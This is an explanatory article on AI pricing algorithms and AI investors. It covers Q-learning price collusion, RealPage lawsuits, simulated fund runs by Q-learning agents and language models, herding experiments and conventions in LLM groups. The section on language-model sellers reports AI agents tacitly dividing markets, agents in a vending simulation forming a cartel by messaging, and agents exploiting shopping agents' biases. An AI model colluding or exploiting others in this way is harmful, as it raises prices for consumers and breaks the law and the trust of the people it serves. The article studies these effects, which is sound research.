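High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a program may have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more profit. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one of two trained programs to cut its price for a single round. In the next round the rival cut its price too, by about 13% if both had been charging €1.78. The first program, now free to choose its own price, also kept it low. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of sessions, the program that was forced to cut its price made less profit than if it had left its price alone.

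The demand formula shows why. In the table below, a seller cuts its price from €1.78 to €1.60, and a short price war follows. (The path of prices is a simplified one.)

| Round | Undercutter's price | Rival's price | Undercutter's profit | Change from €323 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1.60 | €1.78 | €355 | +€32 |
| 2 | €1.54 | €1.54 | €250 | −€73 |
| 3 | €1.62 | €1.62 | €279 | −€44 |
| 4 | €1.70 | €1.70 | €304 | −€19 |
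| 5 | €1.78 | €1.78 | €323 | 0 |

The programs discount future profits by 5% per round, so the later losses come to 0.95 × 73 + 0.95² × 44 + 0.95³ × 19, or about €125, compared with a gain of €32.

This result depends on how quickly the rival reacts. If the rival needed four rounds to respond, the undercutter would collect its extra €32 four times, worth about €119 after discounting. The price war would start later and cost only about €107, so undercutting would be profitable. Software that checks competitors' prices every few minutes removes most of the gain from undercutting.

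A price war can also be much simpler. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment with human participants and a pricing algorithm trained against other algorithms. In training, the algorithm had learned to respond to a rival's price cut by charging the competitive price for one round and then cooperating again.

Calvano and colleagues found more evidence that reactions to past prices mattered. When they removed the programs' memory of the last round, so that a program could not respond to a price cut, prices ended up close to the competitive level. Prices also ended up close to that level when they reduced the weight the programs gave to future profit. Lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35 reduced the profit gain to 0.16.

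### Whether the programs really punish each other

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of programs and then switched learning off, so that each program kept using the strategy it had learned. After a forced price cut, they found the same fall and recovery. They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. This takes no customers from the rival, so there is nothing to punish. But in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival's price fell, from about €1.78 to €1.51, before both prices recovered.

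Their explanation is that once learning is off, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair, so the market moves along fixed paths through the 225 situations. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs, every path ended at the same prices or the same repeating cycle, so these prices would return after any disturbance. Prices return partly because there are so few situations. Even pairs of programs with random estimates, which had learned nothing, went back to their earlier prices 70% of the time.

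Neither finding rules out punishment. A program that reacts to every price change would still make undercutting costly, and the marble comparison does not explain a detail that Calvano and colleagues had pointed out. After a small forced cut, both programs set prices below the cut price before recovering, whereas a marble pushed halfway up the side would roll straight back down.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran a more damaging test, of whether undercutting could ever be profitable. They confirmed that a single price cut lost money in 92% of pairs. They then calculated the most profitable series of prices against each program for a seller that knew exactly how the program would react. On average, this seller would have earned 17.5% more than the trained program did. The gain was still 10.4% in five pairs that they trained under the original stopping rule. So undercutting was profitable with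 the right series of prices, but the programs had never tried such a series, and they had almost stopped experimenting by the time prices settled.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions mathematically. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) analyses Q-learning with limited experimentation and finds conditions under which prices become fixed above the competitive level once experimentation ends. It also explains that economists now call collusion "genuine" if rewards and punishments sustain the high prices, and "spurious" if the programs have simply failed to find a profitable price cut. The evidence now suggests that the programs' behaviour falls between the two, because they deter the simplest kind of undercutting but not the most profitable kind.

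Customers pay the same in both cases. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes an argument that the prices harm consumers however a program arrived at them. The distinction matters more to anyone trying to lower the prices. If the threat were part of each program, a new competitor would face it too. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this by pairing programs from different training runs, with learning still off. On a scale of prices, not profits, where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level, the result fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

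Calvano and colleagues had made the same swap but let the programs keep learning. The profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then rose again. The programs settled in less than a tenth of the original training time, at a somewhat lower profit than before the swap. A regulator who broke up a pair of colluding programs would therefore lower prices for a while, but would have to repeat the breakup to keep them low.

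A common complaint about these simulations is that both sellers nearly always run the same algorithm with the same settings. Real competitors probably don't, and Calvano and colleagues listed this among the open problems. The swap suggests that different algorithms may have even more trouble cooperating, since even identical ones fail at first when paired with a program they weren't trained with. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* adds that there is no evidence that Q-learning is particularly common in real pricing software.

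### How long learning takes

At mid-range settings, the programs tested by Calvano and colleagues needed about 850,000 rounds to settle. If a round lasts five minutes, that is about eight years, and no firm would wait so long. However, prices start to rise well before the end, and a firm can first train its software in a simulated market, which takes seconds. But the simulated rival will differ from the real one, and when programs were swapped, little of what they had learned carried over.

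Faster algorithms considerably weaken this objection. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used a more modern learning method in the same type of market and found that programs could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, which is less than six months at five minutes a round. In 36% of the simulations, punishments made a one-round price cut unprofitable. In the others, profitable cuts typically brought in only hundredths of a percent more, a gain that is hard for a program to detect.

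Frick's programs could also charge any price. Programs in the older experiments chose from a list of only 15, which partly explains their high prices. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the list from 15 prices to 100 but kept the amount of training the same, their price measure fell from 0.64 to 0.24. Calvano and colleagues, who let their programs run until they settled, still found a profit gain of 0.70 with 100 prices. More choices seem to slow collusion but not prevent it.

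In financial markets a round may last a fraction of a second, so millions of rounds fit into a few days or even hours. Calvano and colleagues warned that their model does not describe such markets, where a single trader usually has less power over prices. Dou, Goldstein and Ji have simulated trading programs that use Q-learning, and describe two ways in which these can collude. In one, the programs deter each other through the threat of retaliation. In the other, they share the same errors of learning. This is close to the dispute about pricing programs, with the difference that both answers may be right under different conditions. (Learning investors can also coordinate to their own loss, for example in a run.)

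### How speed raises prices without collusion

Sellers can end up with high prices even if their software never learns and never punishes rivals. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows that it is enough for one seller to be able to change prices more often than another.

One study used about 3.6 million hourly prices for allergy medicines, collected from five large American online retailers between April 2018 and October 2019. Two of the retailers could change a price within the hour, one changed prices once a day, and two changed them once a week. When one of the weekly retailers changed the price of a product, the two fastest made 13% and 34% more changes to that product than usual over the next three days, which suggests that their software was tracking competitors' prices. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest retailer,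 and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more than the fastest.

The fastest retailer is also the cheapest, but its price may still be higher than it would be under competition. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?*, an article about the same research, explains why with an example. Suppose the competitive price is $15 and a fast retailer's software always undercuts a slower one by $3. The slower retailer cannot win customers by lowering its price, because the software will beat that price at once. It does better to charge more and accept being undercut. In the article's example, the slower retailer ends up charging $20 and the faster one $17, both above the competitive price.

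The two sellers from the earlier example show the same effect with a more sensible rule than "always $3 less". Suppose seller 1 can change its price only once a week, while seller 2's software immediately sets whatever price earns the most given seller 1's. If seller 1 charges the competitive €1.47, seller 2 does the same, and each earns €223. If seller 1 charges €1.64 instead, seller 2's best reply is about €1.55:

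| | Both price at the same time | Seller 2 reacts to seller 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 1's price | €1.47 | €1.64 |
| Seller 2's price | €1.47 | €1.55 |
| Seller 1's profit | €223 | €237 |
| Seller 2's profit | €223 | €295 |

Seller 1 earns more than before, although it now loses customers to seller 2. Seller 2 always charges what is best for itself and seller 1 takes that into account, so neither is cooperating. Seller 2 gains most, which gives firms a reason to buy faster software. But Brown and MacKay find that a firm can also gain by being slower than its rival, so the difference in speed can last.

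They fitted a model of this kind to the five retailers and estimated that the pricing software raised prices by 5% on average and profits by 10%, compared with a market in which everyone sets prices at the same time. These figures are model estimates, since nobody has observed the five retailers without their software. The price gaps between the shops are well established, but they may also reflect other differences, such as customers who buy from a familiar chemist without comparing prices.

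Step 1 of the argument about AI agents therefore needs a small correction. Agents can do harm by acting faster than people can check, but here the harm comes from some sellers changing prices faster than other sellers. A person with enough time to check every price change could still find nothing wrong with any of them.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) set out to compare stations that used the software with stations that did not. They had no list of users, so they looked for stations whose way of setting prices changed suddenly and stayed changed. Most of these changes happened around the time the software became available.

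A simple comparison could still mislead, because a station might buy the software for a reason that also affects its profits, such as a new competitor nearby. The researchers therefore used decisions made at the brand's headquarters, since a national rollout makes a station more likely to get the software regardless of local conditions.

After stations adopted the software, margins (the difference between what a station pays for fuel and what it charges) rose, but only at stations with a competitor nearby. In the 2020 working paper by Assad and her co-authors, the increase was 9%. If the software raised margins simply by predicting demand better, stations without nearby competitors should have gained as well.

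They then looked at local markets with exactly two stations. Margins did not change when only one station adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. Tacit collusion would produce this pattern, since one program cannot collude with a person who keeps undercutting it. But Brown and MacKay point out that the same pattern could arise if both stations' software followed fixed rules for reacting to each other. The data include prices but not the software that set them, so we can't tell from them whether the software learned anything.

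### Sellers that run on language models

A language model can predict a price war without this practice. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) examines whether language models collude when they act as sellers.

*Institutional AI* describes another experiment from 2024, in which language models ran firms that could each sell several goods. The models aimed for profit and kept a memory of earlier rounds. Although they could not message each other, they divided the markets so that firms specialised in different goods and competed less. Human cartels also divide markets, which is harder to spot than a common price because each firm may have an innocent reason for what it sells.

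In 2026, Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run simulated businesses, observed cartel behaviour among agents operating competing vending machines. The agents could message one another, so the case is closer to an ordinary price-fixing agreement than to tacit collusion. It raises a different concern, because it suggests that an agent with a goal of making money may propose an illegal agreement if it is able to. However, investigators would be able to read the messages.

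Online platforms can learn such habits too. *Institutional AI* cites a 2026 study in which, without any agreement, a platform and the sellers on it separately learned to exploit the biases of shopping agents, which choose among sellers on a customer's behalf.

### RealPage and the laws on shared software

The largest legal dispute about pricing software concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends apartment rents to landlords. Renters and the US government accused RealPage of basing these recommendations on confidential data from competing landlords. Starting in late 2022, renters filed a series of lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment companies. The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025.

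Unlike the programs in the simulations, the landlords' software did not have to learn to cooperate by trial and error, because the landlords all used the same program. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) distinguishes sellers that learn independently from sellers whose prices move together because they share an AI model. Shared software mainly produces correlated behaviour, which confidential data allegedly made worse in this case.

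Most of the cases have ended in settlements:

- **The Justice Department and RealPage.** A federal judge in North Carolina approved their settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported. According to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*, RealPage may no longer use confidential data from other landlords to help set rents. It did not have to admit wrongdoing, and North Carolina's own case was still going on at that point.
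- **The renters' lawsuits.** On 15 October 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee approved settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 property companies, which deny having broken the law. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, described the case as settled. But the order she quotes dismisses it only for the defendants that settled, and Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*, a Swedish report on the same decision, states that RealPage is not among them and that the case against it continues.
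- **States and cities.** Nine states settled with the landlord LivCor for $7 million in June 2026, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. The District of Columbia reached agreements worth $9.3 million with two more landlords in September, as Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case* reported.

Settlements leave the legal question open, and courts that have ruled on it in other cases disagree. Crowell's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision*, a law firm's summary from 2026, reports that a federal appeals court revived claims against casino hotels in Atlantic City over a shared pricing platform. The ruling widened a split with another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit. The Justice Department's position is that firms can join a collusive scheme just by adopting the same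 tool, and that it needs no evidence of a secret meeting or direct contact between competitors.

Some states have legislated without waiting for the courts. New York and California passed laws on shared pricing software in 2025. New Jersey followed in 2026 with the FAIR Act and the Fair Price Protection Act, which regulate rent-setting software and "surveillance pricing", the use of personal data to decide what a customer pays.

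Rules against sharing confidential data would not have stopped the programs of Calvano and colleagues, which had access only to each other's public prices, and would not affect the fast retailers either. MacKay and Brown told the British competition authority that such pricing may be hard to detect without seeing the software. The Brookings article suggests forbidding software from reacting to competitors' prices, or letting firms change prices only at set times, perhaps once a week. The second proposal would be easy to check but would also prevent useful changes, such as a discount on food that is about to spoil. Calvano and colleagues are more hopeful about enforcement, because an authority can demand a firm's software and test it in a simulated market, which it could not do with a human sales manager. Given the results of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, such a test would also have to include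 the competitor's software, because a program that keeps prices high with one rival may look competitive with another.

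## Simulated runs by AI investors

Learning programs can settle on a pattern that loses money for their owners, unlike pricing algorithms that earn money by keeping prices high. The clearest simulated example is a run, in which investors rush to withdraw because they expect others to do the same.

The standard theory of runs goes back to a 1983 model by Diamond and Dybvig. A bank lends money for years but lets depositors withdraw it at any time. This works as long as only a few want their money on the same day. If many do, the bank has to sell its loans quickly at a low price, and the last depositors to withdraw may get nothing. Each depositor should therefore stay if they expect the others to stay, but try to withdraw first if they expect a run. Everyone staying and everyone running are both equilibria, even at a bank whose loans are good.

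The theory doesn't predict which of the two equilibria will occur. One explanation is that a run starts after a "sunspot", an event with no economic importance that everybody sees and takes as a sign that others will run. Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, object that supervisors can't measure a sunspot or prepare for one. A later approach, the theory of global games, assumes that each depositor has slightly different private information. Under certain conditions this leaves only one equilibrium, so the theory can predict when a run will start. An AI investor faces the same choice between two equilibria, and its choice depends on how it was built.

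### Thirty investors and one fund

*Ex Machina*, a 2026 European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, simulates a simplified run by AI agents on a mutual fund, which pools investors' money and buys assets with it. The fund has 50 investors with one share each. Twenty never sell, and the other 30 are AI agents. Each agent decides, without seeing what the others do, whether to redeem its share (sell it back to the fund now) or stay until the fund's investments pay out.

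The amounts can be read as euros. An agent that redeems gets €1. To raise that euro in a hurry, the fund has to sell assets worth €1.25, and the investors who stay bear the loss. If *W* agents redeem, each investor who stays receives

(50 − 1.25 × *W*) / (50 − *W*) × 2 × θ

The fraction is what remains per share after the hurried sales. The number θ, between 0 and 1, measures how good the fund's investments are, and 2 × θ is the return on that remainder. The table shows what an agent gets for staying in each of three funds.

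| Other agents that redeem | Weak fund (θ = 0.45) | Middling fund (θ = 0.6) | Strong fund (θ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €0.90 | €1.20 | €1.60 |
| 10 | €0.84 | €1.13 | €1.50 |
| 20 | €0.75 | €1.00 | €1.33 |
| 29 | €0.59 | €0.79 | €1.05 |

Every agent should redeem from the weak fund, where staying always pays less than €1, and stay in the strong fund, where staying always pays more. In the middling fund, the right choice depends on what the others do. If nobody else redeems, an agent that redeems gives up €0.20. If all the others redeem, an agent that stays ends up with €0.79, so it should redeem too. The two choices break even when 20 other agents redeem.

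With these numbers, both "all stay" and "all redeem" are equilibria when θ is between 0.5 and about 0.76. A run in this range benefits no one. In the middling fund, the 30 agents would get €1 each instead of €1.20, and the 20 investors who never sell would be left with €0.75.

Anand and colleagues also tested a version with default risk, in which the fund doubles its money with probability θ and otherwise loses everything. The average return is still 2 × θ, so an investor who cares only about the average should behave as before.

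They compared two kinds of agent. The Q-learning investors knew nothing about the payoffs and learned from experience over 500,000 episodes, each with a new value of θ. The game ends after one decision, so there is no future profit to count, and the learning rule is simpler than the one for pricing programs:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × payoff just received

The chance of a random choice started at 100% and was multiplied by 0.99999 each episode. The researchers repeated the whole training 25 times.

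The other investors were 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's R1-0528, a reasoning model from 2025. They had no training in the game. Each copy received a description of the fund with the payoff formula, reasoned about it in writing and answered "redeem" or "stay". The researchers ran each case three times at a temperature of zero, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

| Version of the game | Theory | Q-learning investors | Language models |
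|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows θ, no default risk | All redeem below 0.5, all stay above 0.76, either in between | Switch from all redeeming to all staying at about 0.56 | As in theory at both ends, split in between |
| Everyone knows θ, default risk | The same | Nearly all redeem up to about 0.85 | Almost no change |
| Each agent sees θ with an error of up to 0.05, no default risk | Agents switch at about 0.57 | More redemptions than in theory | Close to theory |

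Without default risk, the Q-learning investors behaved as if each of the others were tossing a coin. An investor with that belief should redeem when θ is below 0.558, which is where the Q-learning investors switched. This may be because the others do choose at random early in training. The investors coordinated perfectly, and above 0.558 they coordinated on the better outcome.

### The hot stove effect

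With default risk, however, the Q-learning investors ran even from funds so strong that staying was the better choice whatever the others did. The cause is a learning error that Denrell and March named the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will avoid cold ones too.

Take the strong fund from the table, with θ = 0.8, and suppose nobody else is leaving. Staying pays €2 four times out of five and nothing otherwise, or €1.60 on average. Suppose also that a program's estimate is exactly right when the fund defaults several times in a row. Each default cuts the estimate by a tenth:

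| Defaults in a row | Estimated value of staying |
|---|---|
| 0 | €1.60 |
| 1 | €1.44 |
| 2 | €1.30 |
| 3 | €1.17 |
| 4 | €1.05 |
| 5 | €0.94 |

After the fifth default, the program estimates that staying is worth less than the certain €1, so it redeems. It then learns nothing more about staying, because it updates only the estimate for the action it has taken. An estimate for staying that is too low therefore persists, while one that is too high is soon corrected because the program keeps staying.

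A random choice to stay can reverse the drop in the estimate, since a single payout of €2 would raise it from €0.94 back to €1.05. But random choices fall from 37% of decisions after 100,000 episodes to less than 1% at the end.

The chance of five defaults in a row at this fund is only 1 in 3,125, but a looser cluster can have the same effect, and long training gives both many chances to occur. The error becomes much more likely when other agents redeem. If 20 of them do, staying is worth €1.33 on average, and three defaults in a row are enough to push an agent's estimate below €1. If all 29 do, one default is enough. Each agent that gives up on the fund makes the next more likely to do the same.

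The course of training fits this explanation. At θ = 0.8 the programs first learned to stay and later drifted into redeeming. Programs with a high learning rate did so earlier, while the slowest learners hardly redeemed within the 500,000 episodes. Anand and colleagues then made defaults milder, so that investors got back €0.75 instead of nothing. They also lowered the payout in good times to keep the average the same. With these changes, the programs stopped running from funds where staying was always the better choice. In another test, the fund could run out of cash, so that the last programs to redeem got nothing. This made redeeming risky too, but the programs ran from even stronger funds, up to a θ of about 0.95.

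*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a summary for a wider audience, calls this outcome "lose-lose", in contrast to the "win-win" of programs that collude on prices. The run is a good example of a misaligned objective, because no program was attacked or faulty in the usual sense and each was trying to earn as much as possible.

How much the group contributed is less certain. A program investing alone could harm itself in the same way, and Anand and colleagues tested single investors only in runs without default risk. The result also depends on how the programs learn. The guarantee for a single Q-learner holds only if it keeps trying every action and its learning rate shrinks over time, and these programs met neither condition. Anand and colleagues argue that real firms would also limit experimentation because it costs money. That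 is true of experiments with clients' savings, but a firm training its software in a simulated market can run many more, so a careful developer could probably avoid this particular failure.

### Why identical language models disagreed

Default risk made almost no difference to the language models, and no copy ran from a strong fund. Each copy played only once, so it had no earlier bad outcomes to learn from. It read that the fund would pay with probability θ and worked out the average payoff, which left it with the same decision problem as without default risk.

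In the middle range, however, some copies redeemed and others stayed. At θ = 0.55, an agent should stay if it expects no more than 13 of the others to redeem. The break-even point implied by the copies' written reasoning averaged 13.6, close to the exact value of 13.3, but they disagreed about what the others would do. Some stayed because they expected everyone to choose the outcome that was best for all. The rest redeemed because they expected everyone to play safe, treated the others' choices as coin tosses, or prepared for the worst.

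Since all 30 copies had the same prompt and a temperature of zero, tiny numerical differences in how the computers ran the model must have been enough to make their reasoning diverge. Anand and colleagues take the disagreement as a sign that the model was reasoning about the problem rather than reproducing a solution from its training data. They base this account on the copies' written reasoning, which another language model sorted into categories, but a model's written reasoning is not always what produced its answer.

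The wording of the prompt also mattered. When it described the same payoffs without mentioning a fund, and called the choices "Action A" and "Action B", fewer copies chose the equivalent of redeeming. Anand and colleagues suspect that mentioning money brings out a caution that models learn from training on human feedback. A version that described the scenario in ordinary language, with dollar amounts and no formula, gave much the same results as the original.

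### How private signals bring language models into line

In another version of the game, no agent knows θ. Each receives its own estimate, or signal, which may be off by up to 0.05 in either direction. This extra uncertainty makes the outcome easier to predict.

An agent whose signal is below 0.5 should redeem regardless of what the others do. An agent with a signal of 0.51 can infer that almost half of the others probably have signals below 0.5 and will redeem. Those redemptions lower the value of staying to less than €1, so it should redeem too. The same reasoning then applies to an agent with a signal of 0.52, and so on upwards. Similar reasoning runs downwards from the agents with very good signals, who should stay regardless of what the others do. The two lines of reasoning meet at a single value, θ*, and every agent should redeem if its signal is below θ* and stay if it is above.

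An agent with a signal of exactly θ* doesn't know how its signal ranks among the 30, so any number of other redemptions from 0 to 29 is equally likely. The fraction in the payoff formula averages 0.874 over these 30 cases. The agent is indifferent when 0.874 × 2 × θ* = 1, so θ* is about 0.57.

The language models followed this logic. At θ = 0.55 every copy now expected the others to redeem below some threshold, so they reasoned the same way and differed only in their signals. In the one round that Anand and colleagues describe in detail, 16 copies redeemed and 14 stayed. The theory predicts an average of 21 or 22 redemptions, but with only 30 random signals, the number in a single round can easily differ from the average by several.

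Some of the copies explicitly recognised the problem as a global game. The prompt described the signals' distribution much as a textbook would, so the models may have relied more on recalling a known solution than they did in the version without signals. Anand and colleagues did not test whether the models would still agree if the prompt described the signals in ordinary language, and they expect more disagreement if the prompt omitted the distribution. Agreement also does not make the fund safe, because agents that all follow the threshold still run from a fund with a θ between 0.5 and 0.57, where everyone would gain from staying.

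The Q-learning investors could not use the signals in this way. They treated a signal only as a label for a situation and could not work out that other investors had seen something different. When the signals were very precise, with errors of at most 0.01, this hardly mattered, and the investors behaved as the theory predicts. With errors of up to 0.05, investors in the same fund often saw different signals. Some redeemed, which lowered the payoff for those who stayed and taught them to value staying less. However, the different signals also kept the investors from all redeeming at once. Without default risk, redemptions in the middle range settled at a level where some investors left and others stayed.

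### A model of faster and more severe crises

Danielsson, who criticised lists of triggers for not being an analysis of systemic risk, offers an analysis with Uthemann in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2025). They use the theory of global games to argue that AI will make crises faster and more severe. Their model describes perfectly rational investors, some of whom have the advantages that the two economists expect AI to have. It does not include learning programs or language models.

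Each investor decides whether to run or stay. A crisis happens if the share who run exceeds the system's resilience, which nobody knows exactly. Running pays 0. Staying always costs *c* and pays *b* only if there is no crisis. As in the fund game, an investor at the threshold considers every possible share of runners equally likely. If resilience is 0.4, that investor sees a 40% chance that too few will run to cause a crisis. Staying is then worth 0.4 × *b* − *c*, which is zero if *c*/*b* is also 0.4. A crisis therefore occurs whenever resilience is below *c*/*b*.

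Danielsson and Uthemann add three advantages of AI to this model:

- **Better information.** If AI gives investors more precise private signals, they make fewer mistakes about the state of the system. Fewer of them run when there is no need, and nearly all of them run when there is. This makes runs more complete but not more frequent, because the threshold stays at *c*/*b*.
- **Common data.** AI systems learn from similar data and have similar designs, so they give more weight to information that everyone shares. If shared information is precise enough compared with private information, the single threshold disappears and both "all stay" and "all run" become possible again.
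- **Speed.** AI investors always get out in time if they run, but people manage it only with probability *p*. If they fail, they end up as if they had stayed.

The last of these raises the threshold. If a share μ of the investors is AI, a crisis occurs whenever resilience is below

(*c*/*b*) × [(1 − μ) × *p* + μ]

Suppose *c*/*b* is 0.4 and people who run have a 50% chance of getting out in time. The threshold is 0.2 with no AI investors, 0.3 if half of the investors are AI, and 0.4 if all of them are. A financial system with a resilience of 0.25 would be safe if all the investors were human, but not if half were AI. In this model, people's slowness protects the system, because they have less reason to run if they may not get out in time.

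These results depend on strategic complementarity, which is built into the payoffs, and assume that AI investors are rational. The formula for speed also assumes that every AI investor gets out in time, however many there are. In a real run, speed helps an investor only if it is faster than others. If all investors had equally fast agents, most would still be too late, and running would look less attractive than the formula implies.

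The first two advantages also have opposite effects. Better private information favours a single threshold, while more shared information favours two equilibria, and the model doesn't show which effect is stronger. Finally, the model doesn't represent how long a crisis takes, since speed appears only as a better chance of getting out. Danielsson and Uthemann expect crises that once unfolded over days or weeks to take minutes or hours. This is plausible because trading programs act quickly, but it doesn't follow from their equations.

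The experiment with language models gives mixed support. Private signals led the models to the threshold that the theory predicts. But without those signals, 30 copies of one model did not act together, even though they had exactly the same data. This suggests that common data and a common design are not enough to synchronise AI investors.

Danielsson and Uthemann also argue that firms come to trust an AI system because it does well in ordinary times, and so let it make bigger decisions. But every crisis is different, so the system's training data contain few examples of what it will face in the next one, and it is least reliable when its decisions matter most. They expect AI to make markets calmer from day to day but extreme events worse.

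### Whether language models follow the herd

An experiment at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had more reassuring results. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models herd, which means ignoring their own information to follow other traders. They repeated a 2009 study by Cipriani and Guarino, in which 32 finance professionals in London traded an imaginary asset, using language models instead of the professionals.

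The asset turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, that is right 70% of the time. The traders act one after another and can see the earlier trades, and the price moves after each purchase or sale. Hansen and Lee used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro, all of which newer models have since overtaken.

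In one version of the game, the price fully reflects the earlier trades, so a trader's best strategy is always to follow their own signal. The language models did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In another version, the price adjusts too slowly, so a trader can sometimes profit from joining the crowd because the earlier trades contain information not yet in the price. Here the models followed their own signals in 97% of decisions and the professionals in 51%. The models never herded in either version.

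The gap in herding itself is smaller than these figures suggest. In a revised version of the study, Hansen and Lee (2026) estimate that the professionals herded in only about 5% to 6% of decisions. More often, they traded against the crowd or did not trade.

The models' independence was also partly a mistake. In one case from the slower market, there had been four purchases and one sale, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 used only its own signal to value the asset, at 70 after a white signal and 30 after a blue one, so it would sell after a blue signal. But the purchases showed that other traders had probably received white signals. Given those trades, the asset was worth 96 after a white signal and 83 after a blue one, both above the price, so the best choice was to buy in either case.

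Trading firms would have a reason to correct this. When Hansen and Lee explained in the prompt when herding was profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the slower market, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to about 15 units of the game's currency. After 100 simulated rounds of trading by agents given this prompt, the price was within 0.13 of the true value in three quarters of the markets. In the worst case, a false signal set off a chain of imitation that left the price wrong by 99.99 on a scale from 0 to 100. This resembles the mixture of calm markets and rare disasters that Danielsson and Uthemann expect. But the simulation assumes that agents never change how they trade, even after such a disaster.

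Hansen and Lee got a more worrying result when they made red the signal for good news and green the signal for bad news, against the usual Western convention. Claude 3.5 then made the wrong trade in every decision, although the instructions clearly explained the colours. Claude 3.7 coped well. If many investors relied on a model with such a weakness, they would all make the same mistake at once without watching each other. A test for herding could miss this correlated behaviour.

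*AI and Financial Stability*, Liu's conference comments on the study, questions how well it matches real markets. Almost everything an AI system knows is public, so it is unclear what the private signal corresponds to outside the laboratory. The human results also date from before 2009, and professionals may behave differently today.

Even a perfect match would not show whether language models would join a run. In the trading game, the asset is worth 0 or 100 whatever the traders do, and other people's trades matter only as information. In a run, other people's withdrawals destroy value for those who stay. A model that ignores what others do may therefore do little harm in the game but lose its owner's money in a run.

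### What happens after the first decision

In the fund game, all agents decide once, at the same moment. No price falls as they sell, so they can't react to a fall, and bargain hunters can't step in as they did after the crash of May 2010. The fund's managers can't suspend redemptions, and the human investors never change their minds. The 500,000 episodes are training, not a market's history, since no real investor would live through thousands of defaults at a single fund. The experiment therefore provides evidence about how different kinds of AI choose between equilibria, but not about how quickly a run would spread or whether people could stop it.

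Anand and colleagues also simulate Q-learning investors and language models separately, leaving mixed markets to future research. In a mixed market, Q-learning investors that redeem too often would lower the payoff for everyone else. For a language model with this information, redeeming would be a sensible choice too, so a learning error in some agents could make it rational for others to run.

Rajan and Ruaño simulated a bank run over several rounds. A language model plays each depositor, who can withdraw or stay and can also post messages that others read. The bank pays withdrawals from cash first, then by selling assets at a discount, and it can process only a limited number per round. Across 4,900 simulated settings, and in further simulations with the language model, more connections among a bank's depositors made runs more likely and faster, even when the bank's finances were the same.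 Trouble also spread from one bank to another, and the risk of failure rose abruptly once the rate of information spillover between banks reached about 0.10.

The simulation reproduced the order in which Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic failed in 2023. However, Rajan and Ruaño had set up the network using Twitter activity from March of that year, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. They describe the work as a proof of concept. Its language models also represent human depositors who read social media, not agents that move their owners' money.

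## Conventions that form in groups of language models

In the fund experiment, the 30 copies of one language model decided only once and knew nothing about each other's past choices, and they often disagreed. Copies that meet repeatedly and remember what happened tend to agree on a convention, which is a shared choice between options that would work equally well, such as driving on the left. Drivers don't have to prefer the left for this to happen, because once enough of them keep left, everyone else has a good reason to do the same.

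In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) found that groups of language models form conventions with nobody in charge, and that a group can lean strongly towards one option even if its members, tested alone, do not.

### The naming game

The experiment uses the naming game, which researchers had already tried with people and with simple mathematical models. Two agents, drawn at random from a group, each pick a name from a list without seeing the other's pick. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Then another random pair plays. Agents earn nothing extra if the whole group agrees.

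Most groups had 24 agents, all running on the same model. The names were single letters. Each agent's prompt contained the rules and a record of its last five games but did not mention a group. The models were Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have long since surpassed all four.

Flint Ashery and colleagues measured how often a Llama 3.1 agent picks each letter after a given history, so readers can work through a small game by hand. Here, four agents choose between Q and M. Their first picks are arbitrary, and after that each agent makes its most likely choice.

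| Round | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A picks Q, B picks M: no match | C picks M, D picks M: match |
| 2 | A picks M, C picks M: match | B picks Q, D picks M: no match |
| 3 | A picks M, B picks M: match | C picks M, D picks Q: no match |

After one game, an agent that matched its partner repeats its letter about 99% of the time, and one that did not match switches to its partner's letter about 97% of the time, so A and B swap letters after round 1. By round 3, three of the four agents pick M. D has just switched to Q, but whichever agent it meets next will probably pick M.

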